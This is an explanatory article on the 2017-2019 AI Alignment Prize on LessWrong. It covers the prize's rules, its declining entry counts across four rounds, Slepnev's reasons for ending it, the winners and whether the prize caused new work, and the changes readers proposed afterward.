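# Why the AI Alignment Prize ended, and what its organizers learned

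## The prize and its four rounds

The AI Alignment Prize was a contest that paid people for work on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. Its organizers ended it in January 2019 because entries had fallen from over 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth and they saw no way to make the prize grow.

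The contest took place on LessWrong, a blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Both professional alignment researchers and amateurs post there, and readers vote and comment on their posts. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the first round there on 3 November 2017, offering $5,000 in prizes and promising further rounds if it went well.

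Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organized the prize and judged the entries. Mowshowitz had played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and then been chief executive of MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015. He now writes a blog about AI. Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, took part in the site's long-running discussion of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites one of his LessWrong posts, a puzzle about an agent that can simulate whoever is trying to predict it.

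The money came from Paul Christiano. He finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behavior. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021, and in August 2026 he went back to it as executive director, as he explained in *Returning to ARC*. At the start he was more than the funder, since the rules gave him the final say over who won. (In the spring of 2018 he was also offering a separate $10,000 for the best evidence that his own preferred approach to alignment was doomed.)

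No organization backed the prize, so two people and their funder had to read several dozen entries on a difficult subject, some of them long technical papers. The prize also lacked the credibility that an institution's name would have given it.

### Prizes and grants

Funders pay grants before the work is done and prizes afterward. To award a grant, a funder has to guess from a proposal who will do well, and loses the money if nothing comes of it. A prize lets the funder see the result before paying, but people who try and don't win go unpaid for their time. In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney (2026) calls grants "push funding" and prizes "pull funding".

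Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily check a solution, and the award brings enough publicity to be worth more than the cash. Alignment work is hard to check. A mathematical proof is far easier to verify than to find, but no test will show whether an essay about the goals of future AI systems is right. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify in advance what a solution to alignment would look like, so a prize has to rely on the judgement of a panel of experts. This makes more work for the judges and tempts entrants to write what they think the judges will like.

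He also points out that the people a funder most wants to reach may be too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of being paid later. A prize of a few thousand dollars, split among several winners, does little for them and better suits people who already have a salary or can do the work on evenings and weekends.

### The rules

Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked for novel ideas about AI alignment, written by the entrant and first published online during the round. Entries could be any length. Technical, philosophical and strategic work qualified, including strategic work on social, economic and political questions. General AI research did not qualify, nor did work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems unless it was relevant to future systems smarter than humans. People entered by leaving a link in the comments or sending an email.

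These requirements were loose, and the organizers applied them loosely. They acknowledged an entry published as a Google document, let teams enter, and said that a paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought could qualify. One reader who already worked on alignment asked whether to stay out, since the point might be to bring in others. The organizers replied that they certainly did not want to exclude experts, which meant that newcomers and full-time researchers would compete for the same money.

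Not everyone realized how little was required to enter. In a comment on the first round's results, one reader wrote that they might have submitted something, but it had never occurred to them that a blog post might count.

Judging was subjective, as the organizers stated in the rules. They published a minimum prize for each place but no scoring scheme. In the first round, first place would receive at least $2,500, second place at least $1,000, and every other winner at least $500. The rules for that round allowed at most five winners, but the organizers named six.

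The organizers also offered feedback on early entries so that people could improve their work before the deadline. Entrants found this useful, and several asked for it. It may also have corrected a flaw in the contest. A commenter on the first announcement pointed out that later entrants can read and borrow from anything posted early, so a person who mainly wants to win should wait until the last day. People who want the field to progress would rather see work posted early, and the feedback gave entrants at least some reason to do that. But giving feedback took time. By January 2018 the organizers were warning that the volume of entries might limit how much they could offer, and Slepnev wrote a post summarizing the comments he had typically sent.

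The organizers publicized only the winning entries. After the first round, a reader asked for a list of all the entries, and one of the organizers declined, saying that much of the prize's value came from "restricting our signal boost to only winners". Another reader objected that the organizers could also publish a full list, clearly labeled, and let people decide what to read. Most of the losing entries were already public, because entrants had linked to them in the comments, but they lacked the organizers' recommendation. The policy makes sense if attention is part of the reward, because recommending every entry wouldn't set any of them apart. It also meant that someone who lost after weeks of work might receive little more than an email.

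### How the rounds went

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the first round a success, with more and better entries than they had hoped for. They tripled the payout to $15,000 and opened the second round the same day, 15 January 2018, with a minimum pool of $10,000 and a promise to raise it again if the entries exceeded their expectations.

On 12 March, with less than three weeks left in the second round, entries were running behind the first round's pace. The round still ended with 37 entries, and the organizers again paid out $15,000. For the third round, they relaxed the rule about new work. Entrants could submit anything they had posted since 1 January 2018, provided they had not submitted it before, so they had six months of writing to draw on. Twelve people took part.

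In response to the drop, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) kept the fourth round open until the end of December, which gave people five and a half months, because they suspected that two and a half had been too short. They also asked each participant to submit a single entry, in several parts if necessary, whereas earlier entrants had sometimes sent lists of pieces on unrelated topics. They offered more feedback than before, saying they would try to give it on every early entry.

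Participation did not recover with the longer window. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the first round drew the most entries with the shortest window of the four (59 days, ending in the holidays).

| Round | Entries accepted | Planned or minimum pool | Entries | Awards | Paid | Entries per month | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov – 31 Dec 2017 | $5,000 (planned) | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about 21 | about $375 |
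| 2 | 15 Jan – 1 Apr 2018 | $10,000 (minimum) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | about 15 | about $405 |
| 3 | 15 Apr – 30 Jun 2018 | $10,000 (minimum) | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | about 5 | about $833 |
| 4 | 15 Jul – 31 Dec 2018 | $10,000 (minimum) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | about 2 | $2,000 |

The last two columns show entries per month of the submission window and prize money per entry. The first round's figures are based on 40 entries, though the reported number was "over 40", so the true monthly figure is a little higher and the true payment per entry a little lower. The third round's figures are based on one entry per participant.

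Entries per month fell to less than a tenth of their initial level, while entries per round fell to about a quarter. The monthly figure probably exaggerates the last drop, from 5 to 2 entries a month, because people tend to finish things shortly before they are due, so there is no strong reason to expect a contest that stays open twice as long to attract twice as many entries.

Payment per entry rose more than fivefold over the same period, mostly because the number of entries shrank. The total payout rose by only a third between the first round and the fourth. Entrants' chances of winning improved, with the share of entries that won something rising from roughly 15% to 40%, and the average award doubled from $2,500 to $5,000. People deciding whether to enter could not have known the exact odds, and the advertised minimum stayed at $10,000 from the second round onward. But anyone who had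 read the third round's results knew that the number of entries had fallen, and it fell again in the fourth round.

The organizers paid only the minimum in the third round but double the minimum in the fourth, even though the fourth had the fewest entries. Whatever had gone wrong by the end of 2018, they still thought the best work deserved more than they had promised. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the last winners on 20 January 2019 in *Announcement* (2019). They credited the prize with stimulating a lot of good work and closed it in the same paragraph.

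### What the counts can and cannot bear

The organizers reported the number of entries for the first, second and fourth rounds but the number of participants for the third, so the counts do not all measure the same thing. Before the one-entry rule, one person could submit several pieces, and it is unclear how the organizers counted them. In the second round, one entrant listed four pieces as "entries", while the organizers accepted four posts by Scott Garrabrant, who had won the first round, as one entry.

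The number of participants probably fell by somewhat less than the drop from 37 in the second round to 12 in the third. If the organizers counted pieces in the second round, and each of the twelve participants in the third round sent three, then almost all of the drop would come from the change in what was counted. That extreme case probably didn't happen, since the organizers had all the submissions and themselves described a drop in the number of entries.

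The third and fourth rounds are easier to compare because, with one entry per participant, the number of entries nearly equals the number of participants. The third round had twelve participants, and the fourth had at least eleven, since one of its ten entries had two authors. The big drop therefore came between the second and third rounds. Participation then stayed low but roughly level, although the fourth round was open twice as long. With only four data points, one of them measured differently, fitting a trend line would be rash.

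The four payouts totaled $60,000, compared with the $35,000 the organizers had planned or guaranteed. They made 17 awards, two of which went to pairs of co-authors.

LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* (2022), gives the prize total as $50,000. The same sentence lists the payouts for the individual rounds as $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000, which sum to $60,000 and match the organizers' announcements. The wrong total seems to be an addition error. Nuño Sempere (2022) created the page, and an early version in its edit history already has the wrong total beside the correct payouts. A later edit fixed a typo in that sentence but didn't change the total.

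## The organizers' reasons for stopping

Mowshowitz and Slepnev explained the decision in two sentences of the closing announcement. They wrote that participation had been slowing from round to round and that they didn't think the prize was worth continuing "in its current form". They said the prize was over "for now", which left room for a different kind of prize later, but they didn't describe one.

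Most of what is known about the decision comes from Slepnev's replies to readers who asked for more detail in the comments. When one asked whether the decision was mostly his and Mowshowitz's, or Christiano's, Slepnev said that he had suggested cancelling and the others had agreed, though he couldn't speak for their reasons. His main reason was that he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause. He thought they had to either cancel the prize or change it so that it would grow, and he had no good ideas for changes.

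This reason is more personal than the one in the announcement. A contest with ten entries a round could be well worth its cost to a funder and still be discouraging to run.

### Slepnev's explanation of the decline

Slepnev thought the prize drew many people in its first couple of rounds because it was new. Once the novelty wore off, people needed another reason to enter, and the prize offered little money or prestige.

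He didn't think the money was a strong enough incentive. He argued that people usually won't work for a chance of being paid unless the sum is absurdly large, and that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He considered prestige the stronger motive, but organizers can't easily hand out prestige that they don't already have. A prize's prestige also depends partly on how many people compete. When entries fall, winning carries less prestige, so fewer people enter the next round, and the prestige falls further. He therefore expected entries to keep falling if nothing changed.

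A commenter pointed out that the prize was small from the beginning, so its size can explain why few people entered but not why the number fell. To explain the fall, Slepnev needs either the novelty effect or the spiral of shrinking prestige. If novelty had increased entries in the early rounds, they should drop once and then hold steady, whereas a spiral should continue until hardly anyone enters.

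His point about money looks stronger when the prizes are converted to hourly rates, which few people who could do alignment research would accept. One commenter, who worked on LessWrong, hadn't entered because producing something likely to win would have taken about a month. The fourth round paid an average of $2,000 per entry, the highest of the four rounds, or roughly $12 an hour for a month of full-time work. The first round's average of $375 works out to a little over $2 an hour.

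However, many entrants didn't need a month of new work. A doctoral student in the thread was sorry to see the prize go because recognition and a bit of money would have been extra motivation to write up finished ideas and get them "out the door". A chance at $5,000 may be enough to make someone spend a weekend writing up an existing research project, even though it's a poor reason to start one.

Slepnev thought that offering ten times as much money, or at least $100,000 a round, might make the prize grow but would mostly attract bad entries. He didn't explain why. Presumably few people could do good alignment work, and most of them were busy, whereas almost anyone could write an essay about AI in the hope of winning a large sum. The judges would then have had to read many more entries to find each good one.

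The prize's history provides only a small test of whether more money attracts more entries. The second round's minimum pool was twice what the organizers had advertised for the first, and entrants had just seen them pay out more than they had promised, but the number of entries still fell slightly. The larger offer may have prevented a bigger drop as the novelty faded, and we can't infer much about a tenfold increase from a doubling. The commenter who had questioned Slepnev's explanation thought that nobody had tried hard enough to offer more money to know whether it would work.

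Outside research gives some support to his view that cash can't easily buy prestige. In early fall 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, looked into a far larger alignment prize that would award tens of millions of dollars or more. Its researcher reported that large cash prizes correlate only weakly with a contest's prestige and visibility, and suggested recruiting prominent sponsors, such as well-known mathematicians, to raise both. The Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, benefit a great deal from their standing among academics.

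This is weak evidence, because the researcher spent about 16 hours on the whole investigation and took the correlation from an earlier review by colleagues. It also doesn't show that a larger prize would attract worse entries. The researcher was more hopeful about that than Slepnev and expected a major prize, aimed at the right audiences, to bring in brilliant people from other fields.

### Would entries have levelled off?

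Another commenter disagreed with Slepnev's forecast and didn't think it made sense to extend a downward trend from only four rounds. Fewer entries would give each entrant a better chance of winning and so a stronger incentive to take part, so the commenter expected the number to settle above zero. The commenter suggested running the prize a while longer, perhaps with adjustments. If a round ever produced nothing worth a prize, the organizers could cancel then and would have lost very little.

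A fall in the number of entrants can both encourage people to enter, by improving their odds, and discourage them, by reducing the prestige of winning. Suppose that ten people compete for $10,000 in prize money, and that the prestige of winning is worth another $20,000 to the winners in total. The average entrant can expect a reward worth $3,000. If five people drop out and the prestige stays the same, that average doubles to $6,000, and some of the five ought to come back. For the average to stay at $3,000, the total reward would have to halve to $15,000, so the prestige would have to fall from $20,000 to $5,000. In this example, the spiral starts only if prestige falls by more than three-quarters when the number of entrants halves.

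There is little sign of such a steep fall. On LessWrong's list of posts about the prize, the original announcement has 95 points, which readers award by voting. The posts naming the winners of the four rounds have 81, 64, 93 and 74, and participation had already collapsed when the third of these appeared. Points are a loose measure of prestige, since voting takes almost no effort and readers can vote years later, but readers don't seem to have thought much less of the prize as it shrank. Comments dropped far more sharply, from 78 on the original announcement to 7 on the third round's results. Some of that drop reflects the fall in entries, because people could enter by leaving a comment.

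The payment per entry is also relevant to the objection. It had doubled by the end of the third round, which people deciding whether to enter the fourth could have worked out, and participation then stayed roughly the same. But the share of entrants who won something had risen only from about one in seven to one in six, because the organizers made just two awards in the third round. The odds of winning didn't improve much until the fourth round, and entrants learned this from the post announcing the end of the prize.

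A fifth round would therefore have been the first in which people knew how good their chances of winning had become. At least one commenter, who hadn't finished a submission in time for the fourth round, had been looking forward to competing in the fifth.

Averages can mislead here, though, because a newcomer's chances may not have improved at all if the weaker entrants left and the stronger ones stayed. One commenter suggested that about 30 people had entered early on and then become discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. The figure is only the difference between the number of entries in the first and fourth rounds, but the commenter had personally felt this discouragement during the second round. Discouragement would fit the timing, since the large drop came after people had seen two sets of winners. It would also suggest that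 entries would stop falling at some point, because people who expected to do well had no such reason to leave.

The evidence slightly favors the objection that participation levelled off. The last two rounds drew similar numbers of people, but the fourth was open for much longer, and two rounds are too few to distinguish a plateau from a slow decline.

The novelty effect, Slepnev's own explanation, also counts against his forecast. Another commenter accepted that effect but argued that the organizers had got more than they expected in the first two rounds, and that the last two were a reasonable steady state for a prize with so little money and prestige. Mowshowitz and colleagues were surprised by the first round's turnout, which fits this view. If that turnout was unusually high, a return to normal afterward didn't mean the prize was failing.

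But none of this would have satisfied Slepnev. The commenter was arguing that the prize could survive, while Slepnev had lost interest in running a prize that didn't grow, even if it drew ten entries a round year after year. Someone asked what would have counted as a success and got no figure in reply.

### Time and quality

When a commenter asked whether there was a clearly better use for the money, an unidentified user replied that the prize was still a good way to spend it and that it mainly took up people's time. Someone then asked whether this meant the judges' time, the user's own or the participants', but the thread contains no answer. LessWrong's summary page lists the time required of the organizers as one of two bottlenecks, along with a lack of prestige, but whoever wrote that may have been interpreting the same reply.

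The organizers read every entry, emailed individual feedback to people who submitted early, chose the winners, wrote the announcements and contacted each winner to arrange payment. The one-entry rule and the extra feedback probably made each entry in the fourth round take longer to handle. The organizers did not say how many hours they spent.

Still, time doesn't explain very well why the organizers stopped when they did. The ten entries in the fourth round should have taken them less work than the forty in the first, even if each was longer. Participants also did much less unpaid work in the fourth round, when six entries won nothing, compared with at least 34 in the first. If time was the problem in January 2019, it should have been a bigger problem a year earlier, when the organizers chose to open a second round.

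A commenter called William reasoned that the prize would seem worth running if it took no time or money, and asked whether the time to judge it or the money to fund it had made it not worthwhile. Slepnev had already said that offering more money was possible, which makes a shortage of funds unlikely. That leaves the organizers' time and their willingness to spend it, and Slepnev's remark about growth was mainly about willingness. People often resent giving time to a project that isn't growing, even when it takes less than they would willingly give to one that is.

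The organizers did not cite falling quality as a reason for stopping, and the generous fourth-round payout of two $7,500 first prizes and two $2,500 second prizes is evidence against it. They may have been less impressed in the third round, when they paid only the minimum, but any disappointment had passed by the fourth.

These payouts reflect only the best entries, and the organizers publicized only the winners, so it is hard to tell whether the typical entry got better or worse. If discouragement drove people away, the typical entry may well have improved, because the people who left would mostly have been those who didn't expect to win. Slepnev's worry about bad entries concerned what a much larger prize might attract.

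### The write-up that Mowshowitz promised

In the comments under the closing announcement, Mowshowitz asked people to bug him if he hadn't written up his lessons from the prize within a month, and to keep doing so until he had.

Readers reminded Mowshowitz about the promised post. One commenter did so about twelve hours early to show how impatient they were to read it. They also asked him to cover the questions they had already put to Slepnev, and were puzzled that the prize's three organizers had engaged so little with readers' questions and suggestions. The commenter argued that if alignment was important, finding better ways to fund it should be a top priority. Another reader jokingly complained of having been beaten to the first reminder. More reminders followed, including one from someone who offered to stop if asked but was otherwise "a fan of helping public commitment get acted on".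 Eventually a commenter looked through what Mowshowitz had published since January, found nothing like the post, and asked whether it had ever come out.

Searches since then have found no published version either. LessWrong's page for the prize lists six posts, the latest of which is the closing announcement. Mowshowitz also posted on his own blog, and the LessWrong list includes a link to a reminder about the second round that he published there. A write-up that he posted only on his blog, or under a title that didn't mention the prize, would be easy to miss.

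The promise of a write-up may have left some readers without answers in the meantime. One was disappointed that a prize was closing when so many people had recommended prizes as a way to fund research, but offered to wait for the write-up if it would cover the subject. Slepnev had spoken only for himself, so Mowshowitz's and Christiano's reasons for agreeing to stop remain unknown. Someone trying to decide how to spend their own money also asked what Christiano would do with the money he was no longer spending on the prize, and the thread has no reply.

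## Whether the prize drew in new researchers or paid existing ones

Most of the prize money went to people who already worked on alignment. The organizers made 17 awards to 14 people. Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared awards worth $38,000 of the $60,000 in prize money. Garrabrant and Kosoy were professional alignment researchers from the start, while Turner was a student researching molecule design.

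Counting the newcomers among the winners is a poor way to estimate how much counterfactual work the prize produced, meaning work that nobody would have done, or that would have come much later, without it. An established researcher may write something only because there is a prize for it, and a newcomer may win with a piece he would have written anyway, and both seem to have happened.

### Who won

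Mowshowitz and colleagues gave each winner's affiliation when they announced the first round's results, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev did the same for the second. The closing announcement gave no affiliations for the fourth round's winners.

| Winner | Affiliation given in rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | 1, 2, 4 (the last with Abram Demski) |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | 1, 2, 3 |
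| Alexander Turner | – | 3, 4 |
| Tobias Baumann | FRI | 1 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | FRI | 1 |
| John Maxwell | unaffiliated | 1 |
| Alex Mennen | unaffiliated | 1 |
| Tom Everitt | Australian National University and DeepMind | 2 (with Marcus Hutter) |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | 2 (with Tom Everitt) |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | 2 |
| Alex Zhu | unaffiliated | 2 |
| Abram Demski | – | 4 (with Scott Garrabrant) |
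| Ryan Carey | – | 4 |
| Wei Dai | – | 4 |

A dash means the person first won in a later round. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment. FRI was the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering in the long-term future, and FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

The three unaffiliated winners received $5,000 between them, a sixth of what the organizers paid out in those two rounds. Even they weren't necessarily new to the subject. Mennen remembered thinking of one of his winning ideas at AI Summer Fellows 2017, an alignment program, some months before the prize existed. The judges gave Maxwell $2,000 for a post because they found its philosophical ideas intriguing, though they said they weren't fans of its overall proposal.

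The awards became more concentrated as the prize went on. Awards that went wholly or partly to Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner made up $13,000 of the $30,000 given in the first two rounds and $25,000 of the $30,000 given in the last two. Some of that $25,000 went to Demski. This is only weak evidence that the judges favored familiar names, because one of the three was a newcomer, and a few strong entrants can easily win most of the money when only about a dozen people enter.

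After the prize ended, the commenter who worked on LessWrong looked through the awards and found that, as far as they could see, the winners either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention for the prize. This roughly fits Delaney's point that people without money can't easily finance their own research in the hope of a prize. But Turner replied that the commenter's description wasn't true of him.

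### What the prize changed for the winners

Garrabrant won the first round with "Goodhart Taxonomy", a post that classifies the ways a measure can stop tracking what you care about once you optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A reader of the results asked whether the winning pieces would have appeared without the prize. Garrabrant answered that he probably wouldn't have finished his, about 20 percent of which had been in his drafts folder for months. He also thought writing it had "jump started" his public writing and led to the other posts he had written since.

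If he was right about this, the first $5,000 led to much more than one post. In the second round he entered four later posts and won again. Another researcher worked with him to turn the taxonomy into a formal paper, entered that too, and was planning a sequel on adversarial cases in time for the third round. Not all of this can be credited to the prize, since Garrabrant was already a professional researcher with a partly written draft and might have started publishing for some other reason. Still, his account is about as good as this kind of evidence gets, because he was describing a specific piece that he had left unfinished for months and then finished when there was a prize for it.

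Kosoy gave a similar account of her essay on a "learning-theoretic" research agenda, a plan for approaching alignment through the mathematical theory of learning. She said in the closing thread that without the prize she probably wouldn't have written it, or at least would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, partly for good reasons and partly because of motivation, but she felt that an essay without them suited this prize. Looking back, she thought writing it was the right decision regardless of the prize.

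So the prize seems to have affected what she was willing to publish more than whether she worked on alignment. A research grant might not have had this effect, because she was already doing the research. She wrote the comment after the prize had closed, so flattering the judges could not have helped her win another round.

Turner's case is almost the reverse. He entered the third round with a proposal called whitelisting, which would limit an AI system's side effects by allowing it to make only approved kinds of changes to its surroundings. He developed it in his spare time while researching molecule design and finishing his coursework. He later estimated that he spent 5 to 10 hours a week on it. For a few months it was also, on and off, the main thing he thought about on walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored. The core idea had come to him within an hour of starting to think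 about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that sets out practical research problems.

Turner had other reasons to do this work. He developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and then extended it as his final project for a statistics course. When he won a first prize in the fourth round, for a different way of limiting side effects, CHAI (2019) called him a former intern in its headline about the award. Turner did not say that the prize had prompted any of his work. It may have encouraged him to continue, but he would clearly have started without it.

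His other third-round piece took much less time. It answered a comment by Demski that the most damning problem with whitelisting seemed to be "clinginess", meaning that a system might also try to stop other people from changing things. Turner thought that solving this would be a good use of an entire summer. He solved it in about 5 hours, then spent 3 hours formalizing the answer and 5 making it look nice. He could finish in about 13 hours only because he had already spent months thinking about the subject. The LessWrong employee who hadn't entered had expected to need about a month, and a newcomer without Turner's head start probably would have needed that long.

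Everitt and Hutter won the second round with a 67-page paper on how a system that learns from rewards can end up with the wrong goals. A commenter said that the paper was already being written and had merely come out during the competition. Neither author seems to have disputed this, and it seems unlikely that two people planned, wrote and polished a technical paper of that length in the round's eleven weeks.

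The award may still have brought the paper feedback. Everitt said that the recognition mattered more than the money, a view he credited to Maxwell, and he asked for comments and criticism. One reader sent detailed notes on individual sections, and Everitt promised to update the draft. He might have received these notes without a prize, but the reader introduced them as notes made while reading "the winner".

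### Readers and losing entrants

Winners are a biased sample for judging whether a prize attracts newcomers, since most beginners will lose to professionals. After the second round, organizers Mowshowitz and Slepnev thanked the losing entrants and told them that "your participation is the whole point". At least 34 entries in the first round won nothing, and little is known about the people who wrote them. One of them, a self-described dabbler in theories of general AI, asked for feedback, got it, and said it had taught them a lot about how people critique such work.

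The clearest report of a newcomer comes from a reader of the first round's results, who said the prize had spurred them to put some actual effort into alignment. They were confident that the money wasn't the reason, and thought feedback wasn't much of a reason either, because anything worthwhile on LessWrong would get comments anyway. Their best guess was that the prize signaled that serious researchers wanted input from "random amateur LW readers like me".

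The original announcement hadn't had this effect. The reader had barely registered the rules and only considered entering after the winners were named, possibly because one of them was someone the reader had once argued with on LessWrong and thought of as an equal. If others react the same way, the choice of winners affects who enters next. Amateurs may be encouraged by seeing a few familiar amateurs on the list and put off by seeing only professionals.

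Some readers did react in the second way. In the closing thread, one said that submitting no longer felt worthwhile, because most winners would be people with some prestige who would have done their work anyway. This reader had stopped thinking about the prize until the post announcing its end. Another wondered whether people disliked competing with experienced professionals who already had funding. The commenter discouraged by the polish of the second-round winners would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motivation, but kept going because the problem seemed to need work.

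The prize did not motivate other people. One considered writing more to compete for the money but did no extra work. Another agreed, and added that they had never felt part of the intended audience.

A reader called Charlie fell somewhere in between. After someone suggested that he enter the second round, he said he would rush a little to finish some work on how words and concepts refer to things, and called this the "prize working as intended". He later reported that his reading hadn't been useful and that he didn't have enough for an entry. The prize did prompt him to do some extra research, but it wouldn't show up in a count of entries. There may have been more such cases, though people who abandon a project rarely announce it.

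These reports come from a few people who were interested enough to comment. They show that the prize motivated some people and discouraged others, but not which group was larger.

### Whether a prize should pay only for work it caused

The argument over whether the prize led to new work began with Everitt and Hutter's $5,000 award. A commenter on the second round's results saw little point in paying for a long paper that was already under way if the goal was to stimulate work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. On this view, the award produced no additional research, and the organizers could have used the money to persuade someone else to start.

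The reply came from Christiano, who was apparently the funder, since he wrote that under a stricter rule "I'd have the money rather than some researcher". He said his long-term goal was a world in which good alignment work was consistently funded and the people doing it had plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would save him some money, but he didn't think it would help bring that about.

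He also thought that the rule would create bad incentives, even if it excluded only the obvious cases. Judges can't observe what a researcher would have done without a prize. Every winner would therefore need a plausible story in which the prize had made a difference, and it would become very hard to tell which of the stories were true. He already wished that people felt less pressure to present their work in this way. (If he was right about that pressure, it's also a reason to discount the winners' own testimony a little.)

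Other readers also argued for rewarding quality alone. One compared the problem to training a forecaster to be well calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The trainer should reward overall accuracy, which poor calibration lowers, rather than calibration itself. Similarly, a funder who wants more good work should pay for good work and let people respond. Another reader pointed out that if the prize was supposed to raise the prestige of alignment research, people had to trust that the judges were choosing the most useful entries. For that purpose, it didn't matter whether the prize had motivated the winners.

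The critic accepted that judges would struggle with borderline cases but thought this winner was far over the line. When someone on the prize's side asked how a rule might draw that line, the critic replied that there shouldn't be an explicit rule, because entrants would learn to game it. The critic preferred to leave everything beyond basic logistics to the judges' discretion.

Christiano's side made the stronger argument. An unwritten standard would still have encouraged people to hide early drafts once they worked out what the judges disliked. It would also have counted against long papers, since hardly anyone can start and finish one in a single round. The most natural test, whether the author had begun before the round opened, would have excluded "Goodhart Taxonomy". It was a fifth written by then, yet it is one of the two best-supported examples of work that happened because of the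 prize.

But defending the award to Everitt and Hutter doesn't settle whether the prize was good value. Paying established researchers well is at best an indirect way to bring in new people, if that is the funder's aim. The disillusioned reader in the closing thread complained in January 2019 that after the first round the prize had become a reward for the best alignment work of the previous few months, when it should have made new research happen. The third round's rules fit that description fairly well, since they allowed posts from before the round opened, which the round couldn't have prompted.

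Another commenter defended paying top researchers even for work they would have done anyway. Taken by itself, this was "burning cash", but the purpose was to change people's incentives over a longer period. If a small number of people produce most of the valuable research, the same few will win for a while, until other talented people notice the steady supply of money and work to reach that level. The commenter thought this could plausibly take more than a year of prizes. Expecting outsiders to beat the best current work within about six months would mean assuming both that alignment was quite easy to make progress on and that many people had the ability to do it.

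The prize ended after 14 months, which is too soon for its record to refute this argument. Total entries could fall even while a few promising people were improving. However, the organizers only ever promised one round at a time, so a newcomer who spent a year learning the subject couldn't be sure the prize would still exist afterward. On the commenter's own theory, that gave people little reason to change their plans.

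### A lesson about beginners

Turner's description of his spare-time research prompted an unidentified commenter to draw the most definite lesson in the closing thread. The commenter, who had also got into the subject by thinking about it for fun, concluded that a prize for the best work wasn't the best use of money. The commenter thought the money would be better spent on getting more people started, probably without a competition, because "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and suggested a flatter subsidy for studying and mentoring.

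The same person promised to "try to talk about it with folks", which sounds like someone involved in running the prize, and may well have been Slepnev. Nothing else in the comment confirms this, so the comment can't be taken as the organizers' conclusion.

The advice is reasonable for beginners. Turner worked on his idea for months without knowing whether anyone would pay for it, and a person with less free time or enthusiasm might have given up. But that doesn't show that prizes for the best work are a poor use of money. Kosoy, who needed no help getting started, had just described in the same thread an essay that such a prize had persuaded her to write.

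Turner was wary of how much people were concluding from his experience, which might not be representative, and he suggested surveying the applicants. The organizers had email addresses for many of them, but searches have found no such survey.

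## Proposed changes and the record of later alignment prizes

Slepnev had no good ideas for making the prize grow, but readers of the closing announcement suggested several. Organizers of later alignment contests tried some of the same ideas, although nothing suggests that they got them from the thread.

### Changes that readers proposed

One commenter, responding to the fall in participation, wondered whether future prizes should accept nominations instead of requiring authors to submit their own work. This might well have brought in more entries, since nominating a post takes a minute and some authors never think to enter their posts. But nominated work already exists, so nominations would have done more to help the organizers find good work than to encourage new work.

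Another commenter wanted a public promise to keep awarding the prize for a set time. Some ideas take six months to develop, and people are more likely to start on them if they're confident that the prize will still be offered when they finish. The only reply in Mowshowitz and Slepnev's thread was that such a promise would be "expensive, in terms of both money and trust".

In hindsight, money looks like a smaller problem than trust. Four rounds a year at the $10,000 minimum would have committed Christiano to $40,000 a year, and he paid out $60,000 in 14 months. But organizers who break such a promise will struggle to get people to believe another, and keeping it would have required Slepnev to go on running a contest he had stopped enjoying. An entrant who had missed the fourth deadline suggested holding the prize once every two years, which would have given entrants more time and the judges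 less work.

The LessWrong employee who had expected a winning entry to take a month suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that didn't succeed. These would have made it less risky to spend a month on an entry, but the judges would have had more work, because they would have had to compare the middling entries as well as the best ones.

The most detailed proposal came from a commenter who thought that people disliked competing with funded professionals. The commenter suggested splitting the prize in two. One prize would raise the prestige of the field and resemble the famous prizes in other subjects. The other would pay people who couldn't get funding elsewhere, or who wanted an alternative to it. This second prize would run continuously, accept nominations, and pay for any work that passed a quality threshold, which the judges could adjust to suit their budget. The judges would subtract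 from the payment any salary, grant or other prize the author had already received for the work.

This deduction is a clever answer to the dispute over counterfactual work, because judges can at least find out whether someone has already paid for a piece of work. Turner's spare-time research would have earned the full amount, while a salaried academic's paper would have earned very little. But the rule would also have produced some wrong results. Kosoy, a professional researcher, might have received little for her essay, although the prize had probably prompted it.

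A commenter also suggested that prizes might reach a tipping point if together they paid enough for a productive researcher to live on. Supporting ten people for a year at $60,000 each would cost $600,000, ten times the total the AI Alignment Prize paid. The commenter asked Slepnev whether he would consider that a "stupidly large sum" and what problems it would cause, but got no direct answer.

### Paying people to mentor

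Other suggestions aimed to help beginners rather than reward finished work. One commenter, who thought alignment research lacked mentors, proposed a smaller prize for anyone who had given a new researcher substantial help with an entry. In another version, people could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, but could then earn a slightly smaller prize each time someone they had mentored won. The commenter recognized that entrants might simply name a friend as their mentor.

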